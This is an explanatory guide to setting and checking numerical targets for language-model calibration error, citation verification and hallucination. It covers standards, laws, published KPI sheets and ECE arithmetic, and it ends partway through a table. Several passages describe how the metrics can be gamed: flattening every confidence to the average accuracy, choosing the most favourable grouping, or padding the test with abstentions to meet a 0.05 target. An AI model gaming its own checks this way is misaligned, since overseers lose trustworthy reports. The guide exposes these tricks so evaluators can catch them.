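# Setting and judging numerical targets for AI calibration error, citation verification and hallucination

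## What a measurable AI objective is and who asks for one

A measurable AI objective is a result that an organisation commits to reach with an AI system, stated as a number that someone can compute and check. Organisations set such objectives to obtain a certificate, meet a legal duty, hold a supplier to a contract, or decide whether a system is good enough to release. For language models, the programs that write the replies in chatbots and research assistants, three measures are common: how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy, how many of its citations pass verification, and how often it states falsehoods or users report them.

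Suppose an organisation runs an assistant that answers questions from its staff and cites documents in support. Its target sheet has three lines:

- calibration error at most 0.05;
- at least 95% of citations verified;
- user-reported hallucinations in under 1% of answers.

The organisation and its sheet are invented, and they are the running example from here on. Each line needs testing before anyone signs it or reports it as met, even though it looks precise. The testing has to start with what the words mean.

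### The vocabulary of a target

A metric is a quantity computed from observations by a stated rule. A threshold is the value of the metric at which a target counts as met or missed. An objective, or target, is a metric together with the value the organisation has committed to reach. On the second line of the sheet, the metric is the share of citations that pass a check, the threshold is 95%, and the objective is the commitment to reach it. The distinction matters because an organisation can have a sound metric with an arbitrary threshold, or a carefully argued threshold for a metric that nobody has specified.

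Every rate also has a denominator, the total it is a share of. If a model gives one answer containing ten claims and one claim is false, the error rate is 10% when counted by claim and 100% when counted by answer.

Confidence is the probability a model assigns to its answer being right. It may take the form of words ("almost certainly"), a number in the reply, or scores inside the model the user never sees.

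A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are right. Calibration error is the average gap between the two, so an error of 0.05 means they differ by about five percentage points.

"Hallucination" can mean a statement that is false or one that lacks support in the source the model was supposed to use, and people switch between these meanings. A faithful summary of an outdated policy document is a hallucination only in the first sense. If the model adds a true fact from elsewhere to a summary, that is a hallucination only in the second sense.

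An abstention is a reply in which the model declines to answer or says that it does not know. Abstentions are neither right nor wrong, so the error rate depends on whether they are included in the total. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, answers 10 incorrectly and abstains on 30, its error rate is 10% of all questions but about 14% of the questions it answered.

A citation is a reference the model gives to support a claim, such as a title, a link or the name of a court case. If the cited work doesn't exist, the citation is a fabrication. If the work does exist, the citation may still give the wrong author or date, or it may be correct in every detail but the work may not support the claim.

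### Standards and laws that ask for numbers

Several standards, laws and official guidelines call for organisations to set or declare such figures, but none of those below specifies a value for calibration error, citation verification or hallucination.

The most direct request for measurable AI objectives comes from ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies issued in December 2023. The standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), contains requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, objectives and processes through which an organisation directs its work with AI. It defines an objective very broadly, as a "result to be achieved", and doesn't mention a number. The requirement for measurability is in clause 6.2. According to a paraphrase by a compliance-software company, Cyberday's *6.2*, the organisation must set AI objectives for all pertinent functions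 and levels, make them measurable whenever feasible, and monitor, communicate and update them. Each objective also needs a documented plan that covers actions, resources, the people responsible, a deadline and the metrics for evaluating the outcome. The three-line sheet is incomplete by these requirements because it has no owner, no deadline and no account of how anyone will evaluate the result.

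According to a note to the definition in ISO/IEC, the organisation sets its own AI objectives, consistent with its AI policy. It must also maintain criteria that separate acceptable from unacceptable risks, and a threshold ought to follow from those, but the organisation writes these criteria too. In *ISO standard offers AI Management System template*, a review for an association of privacy professionals, the data protection officer Henry Davies called the standard "light on detail" and pointed out that organisations must monitor and measure performance but can decide exactly what to measure. An external body can certify conformity, so a buyer may well see a certificate alongside a supplier's target sheet. The certificate is evidence that the supplier has a process for setting and reviewing objectives, but poor evidence that 95% was the right figure, since a supplier with a target of 80%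 could hold the same certificate. In March 2026 the European standards body CEN approved the text as a European standard without modification, so the European edition adds no figures.

The European Union's AI Act is law, but its accuracy requirement applies only to high-risk AI systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, their designers must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy", and the instructions of use must declare both the level and the metrics to customers. What counts as appropriate depends on the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art, according to the preamble on the Commission's *Recital 74* page. Article 15 does not mention calibration, citations or hallucinations, so for now the provider chooses the metric as well as the level.

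That duty does not apply yet. Article 15 was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but that July the EU published an amending regulation that postponed it. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products that already fall under EU safety law. An assistant that answers general staff questions would probably fall outside both groups, but one that screens job applicants would not.

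The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) give as a reason for the delay the late preparation of technical standards, which are supposed to show providers how to comply. For the standard on accuracy, the *AI trustworthiness framework* entry from DIN, the German standards institute, lists a project start date of 4 August 2026, two days after Article 15 was originally meant to apply. According to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* entry, the draft will contain terminology, requirements and guidance for all sectors, so it is unlikely to set a maximum hallucination rate. Galisai (2026), in a white paper from Sapienza University of Rome, argues that general standards should set process duties and the structure of the evidence, while profiles for particular sectors should set the thresholds and acceptance criteria. If the standards bodies take that approach,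 a hospital or a bank may eventually be given an external target, but the operator of a general-purpose assistant may never get one.

In the United States the usual reference is NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), voluntary guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Its companion for generative AI, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), comes closer to the invented sheet than any of the European texts. NIST uses the word "confabulation" for hallucination and covers both meanings with it: false content that a system presents confidently, and output that diverges from the prompt or other input. (It also includes output that contradicts something the system generated earlier in the same context, which a check of single answers would miss.) Among the actions that NIST suggests are these:

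- set minimum thresholds for performance, and review them as part of a "go/no-go" decision on deployment;
- verify the sources and citations in a system's output, both before release and during monitoring;
- evaluate problematic content that users report, and feed the results into updates.

The second and third match two lines of the sheet almost exactly. NIST sets no values for them, but it does set conditions, which are more demanding than a number would be. Organisations should model the measurement error in each metric and show that the metric captures the concept it is meant to capture (construct validity). They should avoid extrapolating from narrow or anecdotal tests. Where they cannot measure a risk, they should record this and explain why. NIST is now revising the parent framework, but the changes it lists would not add thresholds. They come from the White House's AI Action Plan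 of July 2025 and concern references to misinformation, diversity and climate change.

The Australian Government's *Statement 12*, on defining success criteria, is firmer. It says agencies "must" identify, assess and select metrics appropriate to the AI system, and must understand the trade-offs between them. It warns that relying on a single metric could produce false confidence and tells agencies to select several that complement each other. Its list of candidates includes "citation metrics", but the description covers proper acknowledgement of content and ideas, not whether a cited work exists or supports the claim. An agency could therefore adopt a citation metric from this list and still have nothing like the second line of the sheet. More usefully, though only as a "should", the statement tells agencies to verify that a metric correctly reflects errors, and behaves properly when the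 system lacks enough information, before relying on it. An agency that does this will have to decide how its metrics treat abstentions.

### Target sheets that organisations have published

With no official values to copy, organisations write their own. One of the more complete public examples comes from Bizzi, a company whose software processes invoices and similar documents. Bizzi's *KPIs and monitoring* page lists key performance indicators with a target, a warning level, a critical level and a response for each. Two of them concern errors in content:

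| Metric | Target | Warning | Critical | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate | under 2% | over 3% | over 5% | check a larger sample; consider returning to an earlier model |
| Extraction accuracy, critical fields | over 99% | under 98% | under 95% | pause new releases; retrain the model |

Bizzi provides much that the invented sheet lacks. It defines hallucination in the second sense, as content that the source does not support. It states its grading method, in which a language model grades a 1% sample of output and people grade a separate set every week. It roughly accounts for severity by holding critical fields, such as the tax number and the invoice total, to 99% and secondary fields to 95%. It also specifies who sees the results, from the product teams each week to the board each quarter.

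Bizzi does not state what the 2% is a share of. It could be documents, fields or individual statements, which would give very different figures on a long invoice. A measured rate of 2.5% misses the target but triggers no warning, so the sheet prescribes no response to it. Bizzi says it chose these metrics because the indicators for automation and extraction accuracy give the company a reason to automate more, while those for hallucination and cost give it a reason to hold back when automation becomes unsafe or uneconomic. That is a sensible argument for measuring hallucination, but Bizzi does not explain how it arrived at 2%, 3% or 5%, and the same argument would support a limit of 1% or 4% equally well.

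Organizations can also copy objectives from templates. The compliance vendor ISMS.online offers model objectives for responsible AI, including that at least 98% of outputs come with an explanation and that outcomes differ by less than 4% across age and gender. Its worked example covers mapping external rules, setting the metric, assigning an owner, scheduling reviews and filing the evidence, but has no step for deriving the 98%. The metric also counts every explanation, whether or not it is useful. Anyone who copies a figure from such a template gets it without the reasoning that might justify it, which becomes a problem once the figure is public. Texas has already reached a settlement with a company over a hallucination rate the company had advertised.

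### Three questions for every target

Does the sheet define what it counts? "95% of citations verified" could mean that 95% of the cited works exist, or that 95% of them support the sentences that cite them. The same assistant could easily meet the target under one reading and miss it badly under the other.

A measurable objective needs a quantity that someone can measure precisely enough to tell a pass from a miss. If a reviewer checks 40 citations and finds 38 of them sound, the measured rate is 95%. But an assistant whose true rate is only 90% would do that well or better more than one time in five, if its errors fall at random.

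NIST treats risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how bad its consequences would be. A simple rate measures only the likelihood, so it can be a poor guide to harm. The third line of the sheet gives a wrong room number the same weight as a wrong drug dose, and it counts neither mistake if the user never notices it.

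## Computing calibration error for a language model

The first line of the invented target sheet sets calibration error at 0.05 or less. Testing the assistant against it takes five steps:

1. Choose questions whose answers someone can check, as close as possible to the ones the assistant will face in use.
2. Obtain an answer to each question, and a confidence between 0 and 1 for each answer.
3. Grade each answer as right or wrong.
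4. Group the answers by confidence.
5. In each group, compare the average confidence with the share of right answers, then average the gaps.

The arithmetic in the last step is easy. The second step causes most of the difficulty because a language model has no single confidence value to look up, and different ways of getting one can give results that differ by several times the 0.05 that the target allows.

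### From 200 answers to one number

Suppose the organisation puts 200 questions to its assistant, which attaches a confidence of 0.9, 0.7 or 0.5 to every answer. After grading, the results look like this:

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Share of all answers | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100 | 80 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.050 |
| 0.7 | 60 | 45 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.015 |
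| 0.5 | 40 | 12 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.2 | 0.040 |

This is a reliability table. At 0.9 confidence, a calibrated assistant would get 90 of the 100 answers right. This one got 80, so it is overconfident. It is more overconfident at 0.5, where it got only 12 of the 40 answers right, and slightly underconfident at 0.7. On a graph of accuracy against confidence, a calibrated assistant's points would lie on the diagonal. This assistant's points at 0.5 and 0.9 are below the diagonal, and its point at 0.7 is just above it.

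The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE, which weights each gap by the group's share of the answers:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_m}{N}\,\lvert \text{acc}_m-\text{conf}_m\rvert$$

Here M is the number of groups, N is the total number of answers, and n_m is the number of answers in group m. acc_m is the share of those answers that are correct, and conf_m is their average confidence. For the table, the ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.105, so the assistant misses the target by a wide margin.

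The vertical bars mean that every gap counts as positive. Without them, the underconfident row would cancel part of the other two, and the total would be 0.075. Groups that are too wide allow the same cancellation. If the evaluator merges the two lower rows, the merged group has 100 answers, with an average confidence of 0.62 and an accuracy of 0.57, and the ECE drops to 0.075 although no answer has changed. Merging groups never raises the ECE. Very small groups can inflate it, because chance alone produces gaps in them. *The Confidence Trap* (Sabir, Kängsepp and Sharma, 2026) describes the two common ways of drawing the boundaries: groups of equal width, such as ten bands of 0.1 each, and groups with equal numbers of answers.

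Their study also shows that the meaning of an ECE value depends on what counts as a correct answer. They tested how confidently six open models filled in "him" or "her" in sentences about occupations, and counted a choice as correct when it matched the stereotype that human annotators had picked out. A low ECE in this test means that the model's confidence tracks human bias. *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a test of research-level proofs, counts a proof as correct when a verifier accepts it. The ECE formula is the same whatever the grading rule, so the rule has to be reported with the number.

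### Three sources of confidence

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before each token, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities with a standard formula. In a multiple-choice test, the evaluator can read the probability of "B" at the point where the answer letter goes. For a longer answer, the evaluator combines the probabilities of its tokens, often with a geometric mean so that long answers don't look less certain just because they are long. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that token probabilities are the only confidence signal built into how a model works. To read them, an evaluator needs either the model's weights or an interface that returns token probabilities, which many commercial services don't offer.

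Another problem is that token probability measures how likely the model was to write those exact words, which is slightly different from how likely the answer is to be correct. If the model might equally well write "Paris" or "the city of Paris", the two phrasings split the probability and each looks doubtful. A variant called P(True) avoids this problem. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) uses a version in which the evaluator shows the model the question and its own full response, asks whether the answer is true or false, and reads the probability of the token for "true". This is closer to a judgement of correctness, but it still needs access to token probabilities.

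The second source is a percentage that the model states. Anyone who can send the model text can ask for one, and *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* does so with a scale from 0, "completely unsure", to 100, "absolutely certain". The model generates this number as text, so it need not agree with the token probabilities. Sometimes the model doesn't give a number at all. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, tested small open models and found that with one prompt wording, Mistral-7B gave a readable number in only 0.2% of its replies on one benchmark. It did far better with the other wordings. Many assistants instead express doubt in words like "probably". *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) treats these hedges as a separate signal, which requires mapping each phrase to probabilities.

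The third source is agreement. The evaluator asks the same question many times and uses the share of replies that give the same answer as the confidence. This also requires only text, but much more of it, and a rule for deciding when two answers match. Agreement measures consistency, so a model that gives the same wrong date 50 times out of 50 gets a confidence of 1.

#### How far the sources disagree

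On MMLU-Pro, an exam with ten options per question, Karmakar and Chatterjee computed the ECE of five models from both token probabilities and stated confidence. The ECE from stated confidence was higher for all five, by 0.286 to 0.582. Llama-3.2-3B, which got 23% of the questions right, had a token ECE of 0.085 and a stated ECE of 0.625. On easier benchmarks, the stated ECE was usually about the same or lower. By contrast, *Emotion Entanglement and Bayesian Inference for Multi-Dimensional Emotion Understanding* (2026) found that, on judgements about emotions, token confidence averaged at least 0.92 in every open model while accuracy ranged from 0.71 to 0.84, but several of the same models understated their confidence when asked to rate it from 1 to 5. So no fixed correction converts one kind of confidence into the other.

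"Token probability" can refer to several measurements. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested five open models on four question sets, for a total of 20 settings. They kept each answer, its stated confidence and its grade fixed, and varied only the text placed before the answer when measuring its token probability. The average token score was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answer. The gap in ECE between stated and token confidence averaged 0.304 with the bare question, and changing the text moved it by 0.287 on average. In 8 of the 20 settings, changing the text also changed which of the two looked better calibrated. The prompt that produced the answer seems the better choice, since with any other text the score describes an answer the model did not give in response to that text. A report that says only "token probabilities"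 doesn't tell the reader which text was used.

Karmakar and Chatterjee found another such choice in their own software. An evaluator can use the raw probability of an answer letter, or rescale the probabilities of the valid letters to add up to 1. Switching between such definitions changed the ECE by 0.149 on average, about three times the maximum ECE allowed on the sheet.

Some evaluators adjust a model's confidence before they measure its calibration error. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports ECEs of 0.16 to 0.27 for stated confidence across four models, and 0.03 to 0.11 for token confidence after temperature scaling, which rescales the model's probabilities to fit its accuracy. The comparison favours token confidence because only those scores were corrected. An organisation may reasonably correct its assistant's confidence in the same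 way, but it must then measure the ECE on questions it did not use for the correction and show users the corrected confidence.

*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) provides the clearest example for the target sheet. It compares three confidence signals on the same 842 questions. One is a probe, a small model that estimates confidence from the language model's internal state.

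| Signal | ECE, 15 groups | ECE, 10 groups |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.0366 | 0.0326 |
| Internal probe | 0.0500 | 0.0338 |
| Behavioural consensus | 0.0704 | 0.0680 |

With an ECE limit of 0.05, stated confidence passes and consensus fails. The probe's ECE is exactly at the limit with 15 groups and well below it with 10. Stated confidence had a low ECE partly because it stayed near the models' overall accuracy of 28% for nearly every answer, which does little to separate right answers from wrong ones.

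Because the results vary so much, it is sensible to test the confidence signal that people or software act on. The organisation should test the stated percentage if the assistant shows staff "90% sure", or the underlying score if software uses it to pass low-confidence answers to a human reviewer. The evidence on recent models' stated confidence is not encouraging. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models from six laboratories, including Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. When the evidence was buried, the models stated a confidence above 80 for 120 of their 167 wrong answers. That share is not a calibration error, since it leaves out the right answers, but the study also found that the models routinely claimed 90 to 100% confidence and were right far less often.

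### Open-ended answers and Sem-ECE

Staff rarely ask multiple-choice questions. If someone asks who approves a travel claim, "the head of finance" and "your claim goes to the finance director" may be the same answer, but a program that compares strings will count them as two. In *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) built Sem-ECE, a version of the agreement method that handles such answers. They ask each question 50 times, and a second language model sorts the replies into classes that share a meaning. They take the largest class as the model's answer and its share of the replies as the confidence, so 35 matching replies out of 50 give 0.7. They then grade that answer against a reference and compute the ECE over ten groups of equal width.

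Using the same 50 replies both to pick the most common answer and to measure its share tends to overestimate the model's support for that answer. If a model is split evenly between two answers, one of them will usually come out ahead by luck in any batch of 50, and the winner's share will average about 56% rather than the true 50%. Wang and colleagues therefore offer a second estimator, which picks the answer from 25 of the replies, measures how often it occurs in the other 25, and averages the results over ten random splits. This removes the upward bias but introduces an apparently smaller downward one, because the first half sometimes picks an answer that is not the model's most likely answer. Both biases vanish as the number of replies grows.

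They tested five commercial models on SimpleQA (short factual questions), PopQA (questions about lesser-known people and things) and Humanity's Last Exam (a very hard academic test). Each cell below gives the ECE from stated confidence, then the ECE from the split-sample estimator.

| Model | SimpleQA | Humanity's Last Exam | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.52 / 0.18 | 0.68 / 0.45 | 0.38 / 0.26 |
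| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.20 / 0.35 | 0.46 / 0.44 | 0.28 / 0.39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.38 / 0.17 | 0.79 / 0.52 | 0.46 / 0.31 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.61 / 0.35 | 0.73 / 0.58 | 0.43 / 0.30 |
| Mistral Large | 0.60 / 0.51 | 0.81 / 0.67 | 0.47 / 0.47 |

The split-sample figure is lower than the stated-confidence figure in 12 of the 15 pairs. It never exceeds the figure from the simpler estimator, which uses all 50 replies for both steps. Claude on SimpleQA is one of the three exceptions. It was right on 48% of the questions, but its replies agreed with each other about 84% of the time, so it often gave the same wrong answer repeatedly. Its stated confidence was lower and closer to its actual accuracy.

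I would not read the table as a clean contest, though, and neither should someone choosing a method for a target sheet.

The stated figure averages the percentages from all 50 replies, including those that gave some other answer, and counts a missing percentage as 100%. A lower ECE is also not always closer to the true error. According to Wang and colleagues' analysis, the split-sample estimator is lower and closer to the true error when the model's two leading answers are within about nine percentage points. At somewhat wider margins it is lower but further from the true error, and at large margins the two estimators agree. The table does show how far these results are from the target, since the smallest ECE is 0.17. The questions are harder than most staff queries, with accuracy between 5% and 61%, so the assistant may do better on the queries it actually receives. Testing that with this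 method would require collecting and sorting 10,000 replies for a set of 200 questions.

### The variant reported with Humanity's Last Exam

Many published calibration figures come from Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, or from tests that copy their method. The exam has 2,500 expert-level questions with short, checkable answers. The model states a confidence with each answer, and another model, o3-mini, grades the answer against the reference. The error is a root mean square, which squares each gap before averaging and takes the square root at the end:

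$$\text{RMS error}=\sqrt{\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_m}{N}\,(\text{acc}_m-\text{conf}_m)^2}$$

For the 200-answer example, the RMS error is the square root of 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.0025 + 0.2 × 0.04, or about 0.117, compared with an ECE of 0.105. Squaring gives large gaps more weight, so with the same groups the RMS error is never below the ECE. The two measures usually group the answers differently as well. For the RMS error, as *AssertBench* (2025) describes, the code sorts the answers by confidence and cuts the list into groups of a fixed size, 50 in that study and 40 in *TCSAlgBench*. Models often repeat round numbers, so a cut can fall in the middle of a long run of answers at 90%. Which of those answers go into which group then depends on how the software ordered the ties.

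The leaderboard gives calibration error in percentage points. According to Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* page, models typically had errors above 80 and accuracy below 10% when the exam was first published in early 2025. After a September 2026 update to the leaderboard, the most accurate model got 54.8% of the questions right, with an error of 39. The next two models got 46.5% and 46.4% right, with errors of 20 (the lowest on the leaderboard) and 51, respectively. Wikipedia's *Humanity's Last Exam* article reports some of Scale's figures from May 2026, with errors of 51 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 50 for Muse Spark, 47 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 38 for GPT-5.4 Pro.

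Part of this fall would have happened even if models had not become better at judging their own answers. A model that says 90% every time has an error of 85 when it gets 5% of the questions right, and of 40 when it gets half of them right. The model with an error of 20 can't have stated an average confidence much above two-thirds, so higher accuracy doesn't fully explain its lower error. Nor does high accuracy guarantee good calibration. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which scores calibration with a different formula, the most accurate of 15 models was not the best calibrated.

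Some of the measured error came from mistakes in the exam. *HLE-Verified* (2026) corrected faulty questions and answers and ran the models again. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy rose from 40% to 48%, and its calibration error fell from 56 to 49. On the revised questions alone, the error fell from 74 to 45. An organisation that writes its own test questions can expect the same effect on a smaller scale, because every wrong reference answer makes a confident, correct assistant look overconfident.

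Scale Labs treats high calibration error with low accuracy as strong evidence of hallucination. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) objects that a model can hallucinate without any calibration error. For example, a model that answers every question wrongly and gives each answer 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero. The target sheet therefore needs a target for hallucination (line three) as well as one for calibration error (line one).

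### Giving the target one meaning

When the assistant replies that it doesn't know, there is no answer to grade, and how the evaluator counts that reply can by itself decide the result. Some evaluators might drop such replies, and others might enter them as wrong answers with a confidence of 0. The second method adds a group with no gap between confidence and accuracy, which reduces the weight of every other group in the average. In the 200-answer example, adding 220 abstentions this way would lower the ECE from 0.105 to exactly 0.05, so the assistant would meet its target even though its 200 answers were just as overconfident.

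"Calibration error at most 0.05" acquires a meaning once the sheet settles these points. The entries on the right are one reasonable set for the invented organisation:

| What to specify | Entry for the staff assistant |
|---|---|
| Source of confidence | the percentage shown to staff; report the share of replies without a readable one |
| Question set | a random sample of recent staff questions, with reference answers checked by the department responsible |
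| Grading rule | right if it matches the reference in meaning; partly right counts as wrong |
| Abstentions | left out of the ECE, with their number reported beside it |
| Formula | ECE, with gaps weighted by group size |
| Grouping | ten groups of equal width, fixed before the test |

Other entries could be just as defensible, but the organisation has to choose them before it sees the results. It should also keep the prompt fixed, because wording changed the figures so much in Kim and Kang's tests and in Karmakar and Chatterjee's. If a supplier then offers an ECE of 0.04, computed from token probabilities on a multiple-choice exam, the organisation can see that the figure measures something different from what it wrote on its sheet.

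## When a low calibration error misleads

An organisation can still draw the wrong conclusion from ECE after settling how to compute it. A short test overstates ECE, so a well-calibrated assistant can fail. An assistant can also score well on a test of any length with confidence figures that help nobody, or that are too high for one department's questions and too low for another's.

### Why short tests inflate ECE

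Suppose an assistant is perfectly calibrated and its confidence is always close to 80%. The organisation asks it 200 questions, sorts the answers by confidence and divides them into ten groups of 20. The assistant should average 16 right answers per group, but it will get exactly 16 in only about one group in five. If it gets 14 or 18, that group will show a gap of 0.10 between its confidence and its accuracy, entirely by chance.

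Because ECE counts every gap as positive, these accidents add up instead of cancelling. In a group of n answers, each with probability p of being right, the average gap from chance is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\times\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The second factor is the standard deviation of the group's accuracy, and the first, about 0.8, converts it to an average distance. With p = 0.8 and n = 20, the result is 0.07. So this assistant has an average ECE of about 0.07, and it misses the 0.05 target more than four times in five although its confidence is exactly right. Larger groups reduce the problem slowly:

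| Questions | Answers in each of ten groups | Average ECE of the perfectly calibrated assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20 | 0.07 |
| 400 | 40 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.03 |
| 4,000 | 400 | 0.016 |

Halving the chance error takes four times as many questions. The organisation could instead keep its 200 questions and use only two groups of 100, which also lowers the chance error to 0.03, but overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel out within such wide groups.

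The same arithmetic applies to the 200-answer example from the previous section, with its groups of 100, 60 and 40. A perfectly calibrated assistant with those confidences would show an ECE of about 0.04 by chance, so the measured 0.105 is too large to attribute to chance. Subtracting 0.04 and reporting 0.065 would be wrong, though, because chance adds less to a gap that is already large.

Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, used simulations to measure this bias for realistic models, because the true calibration error can't be determined from a finite test set. They took the outputs of ten trained image classifiers and fitted one curve to the confidence scores and another to the relation between confidence and accuracy. From these curves they could calculate the true error, generate artificial test sets, and compare the true error with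 the average estimate. The bias grew as the true error shrank, and was worst for perfectly calibrated models. The estimate is therefore least reliable for the models that should meet a calibration target.

They compared several ways of reducing the bias:

- **Equal-sized groups.** These had less bias than groups of equal width. Most of the classifiers' scores were high, so equal-width bands left the lower bands nearly empty.
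- **Debiasing.** An estimator from earlier work estimates how much chance contributes to each group's gap and subtracts it.
- **ECE-sweep.** Their own method starts with a few equal-sized groups and adds more for as long as accuracy keeps rising with confidence. When a more confident group turns out less accurate than the group below it, the method treats this as noise and goes back to the last number of groups that worked.

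In simulations based on the real classifiers, ECE-sweep had about 30% less bias on average than the debiased estimator when both used equal-sized groups. The debiased estimator did better for perfectly calibrated models, so it is probably the better choice for checking a strict target. The sheet's entry of "ten groups of equal width" should change accordingly. An assistant that states only a few round percentages is an exception. Equal-sized groups would split identical values, and one group per stated value is simpler.

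No estimator makes a very small test reliable. In a further simulation, Roelofs and colleagues needed more than 10,000 answers to detect a root-mean-square calibration error of 2%, and with fewer than 500 answers they could reliably detect only errors above 10%. Their classifiers sorted images, but language models have the same problem because this noise depends on the number of answers and the spread of confidence. A test of 200 questions can't distinguish an assistant with a true error of 5% from a perfect one.

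Some researchers report an interval with the ECE. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026), for example, resamples its test set 5,000 times and reports the range that covers 95% of the resulting ECEs. This is worth doing because it shows how much the estimate varies, but it does not remove the bias.

### Measures that need no groups

In *Metrics of Calibration for Probabilistic Predictions*, a 2022 study from Meta, Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues object to the grouping itself because the choice of groups is fairly arbitrary, which lets an analyst "fudge results", deliberately or not. They consider this especially troublesome where regulators want one standard for everyone. Unless the contract fixes the grouping, a supplier could compute ECE under six groupings and report the lowest figure without breaking any rule.

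Their alternative is a running total. The evaluator sorts the answers from least to most confident and goes through them in order. A right answer adds 1 minus its confidence to the total, and a wrong answer subtracts its confidence. Dividing by the number of answers keeps the total between −1 and 1. The total stays near zero if the model is calibrated and falls steadily through a stretch of overconfident answers. The evaluator can summarize it by its greatest distance from zero or by its range, the highest value minus the lowest.

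In the 200-answer example, the total falls from zero to −0.04 after the 40 answers given at 50% confidence. It rises to −0.025 after the answers at 70%, which are slightly underconfident, and ends at −0.075 after the answers at 90%. The range is therefore at least 0.075, and it can be a little larger depending on the arbitrary order of answers with equal confidence. A perfectly calibrated assistant with the same confidences would have a range of about 0.045 by chance.

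The cumulative measures are also noisy on small tests, but their noise shrinks as the whole test grows, while the noise in ECE depends on the size of each group. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues prove that if an evaluator keeps narrowing the groups without putting more answers in each, ECE never falls to zero for a perfectly calibrated model, however long the test. On an image classifier tested with 1.28 million pictures, ECE changed little over a wide range of group numbers, and they accept that it could be a decent metric at that scale. For single categories of 1,300 pictures, it varied enormously with the number of groups, and an organisation's own test set will usually be closer to that size.

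In *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025) propose that a calibration measure should meet two requirements. People should be able to estimate it from data, and a low value should guarantee something about decisions based on the confidence. They argue that ECE meets the second requirement but, in many practical cases, not the first. Their Cutoff Calibration Error, which checks calibration over intervals of confidence, meets both. According to *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026), a newer measure called rankECE does too.

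ECE is still used despite this criticism. Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, wonders whether this is because it is easy, intuitive and good enough for most purposes. It may be good enough for the target sheet, provided the test has a few thousand questions and the sheet fixes the groups. An organisation that changes to a cumulative measure can't keep the 0.05 target, because the scales differ. The same 200 answers gave 0.105 on one and about 0.075 on the other.

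### Confidence that is calibrated and useless

The assistant in the 200-answer example got 137 answers right, or 68.5%. If its developer replaced every confidence score with 68.5%, all the answers would fall into one group whose confidence equals its accuracy, and the ECE would be zero. The assistant would go from missing the target badly to meeting it, but its confidence scores would no longer help staff decide which answers to doubt.

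Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, estimated a real image classifier's accuracy on 10,000 images and used that single figure as its confidence on 40,000 others. ECE fell from 9.42 to 0.18 percentage points. Temperature scaling, a standard and legitimate correction, reduced it only to 2.59. Accuracy stayed the same, so reporting only accuracy and ECE, as several influential papers did, would have made the trick look like the best method.

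The Brier score exposes it. This is the average squared distance between the confidence and the outcome:

$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i-y_i)^2$$

Here c_i is the confidence in answer i, and y_i is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A lower Brier score is better. An answer given at 90% confidence scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so a model gets its best expected score by giving its true probability of being right. In Chidambaram and Ge's experiment, the Brier score (multiplied by 100) rose from 22.73 to 27.51 under the constant confidence, and fell to 21.95 under temperature scaling.

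When all the answers in a group share one confidence, the Brier score splits exactly into three parts:

$$\text{Brier}=\underbrace{\sum_{m}\frac{n_m}{N}(\text{acc}_m-\text{conf}_m)^2}_{\text{calibration}}-\underbrace{\sum_{m}\frac{n_m}{N}(\text{acc}_m-\text{acc})^2}_{\text{resolution}}+\underbrace{\text{acc}(1-\text{acc})}_{\text{base uncertainty}}$$

The calibration term is the average squared gap. Resolution measures how far the groups' accuracies are from the overall accuracy, acc, so it is high when high-confidence answers are mostly right and low-confidence answers mostly wrong. Base uncertainty depends only on overall accuracy and is greatest when that accuracy is 50%. The table shows this split for the assistant as tested, the constant version, and a version that keeps the three groups but corrects their confidences to their test accuracies of 80%, 75% and 30%.

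| | As tested | Always 68.5% | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.105 | 0 | 0 |
| Calibration term | 0.014 | 0 | 0 |
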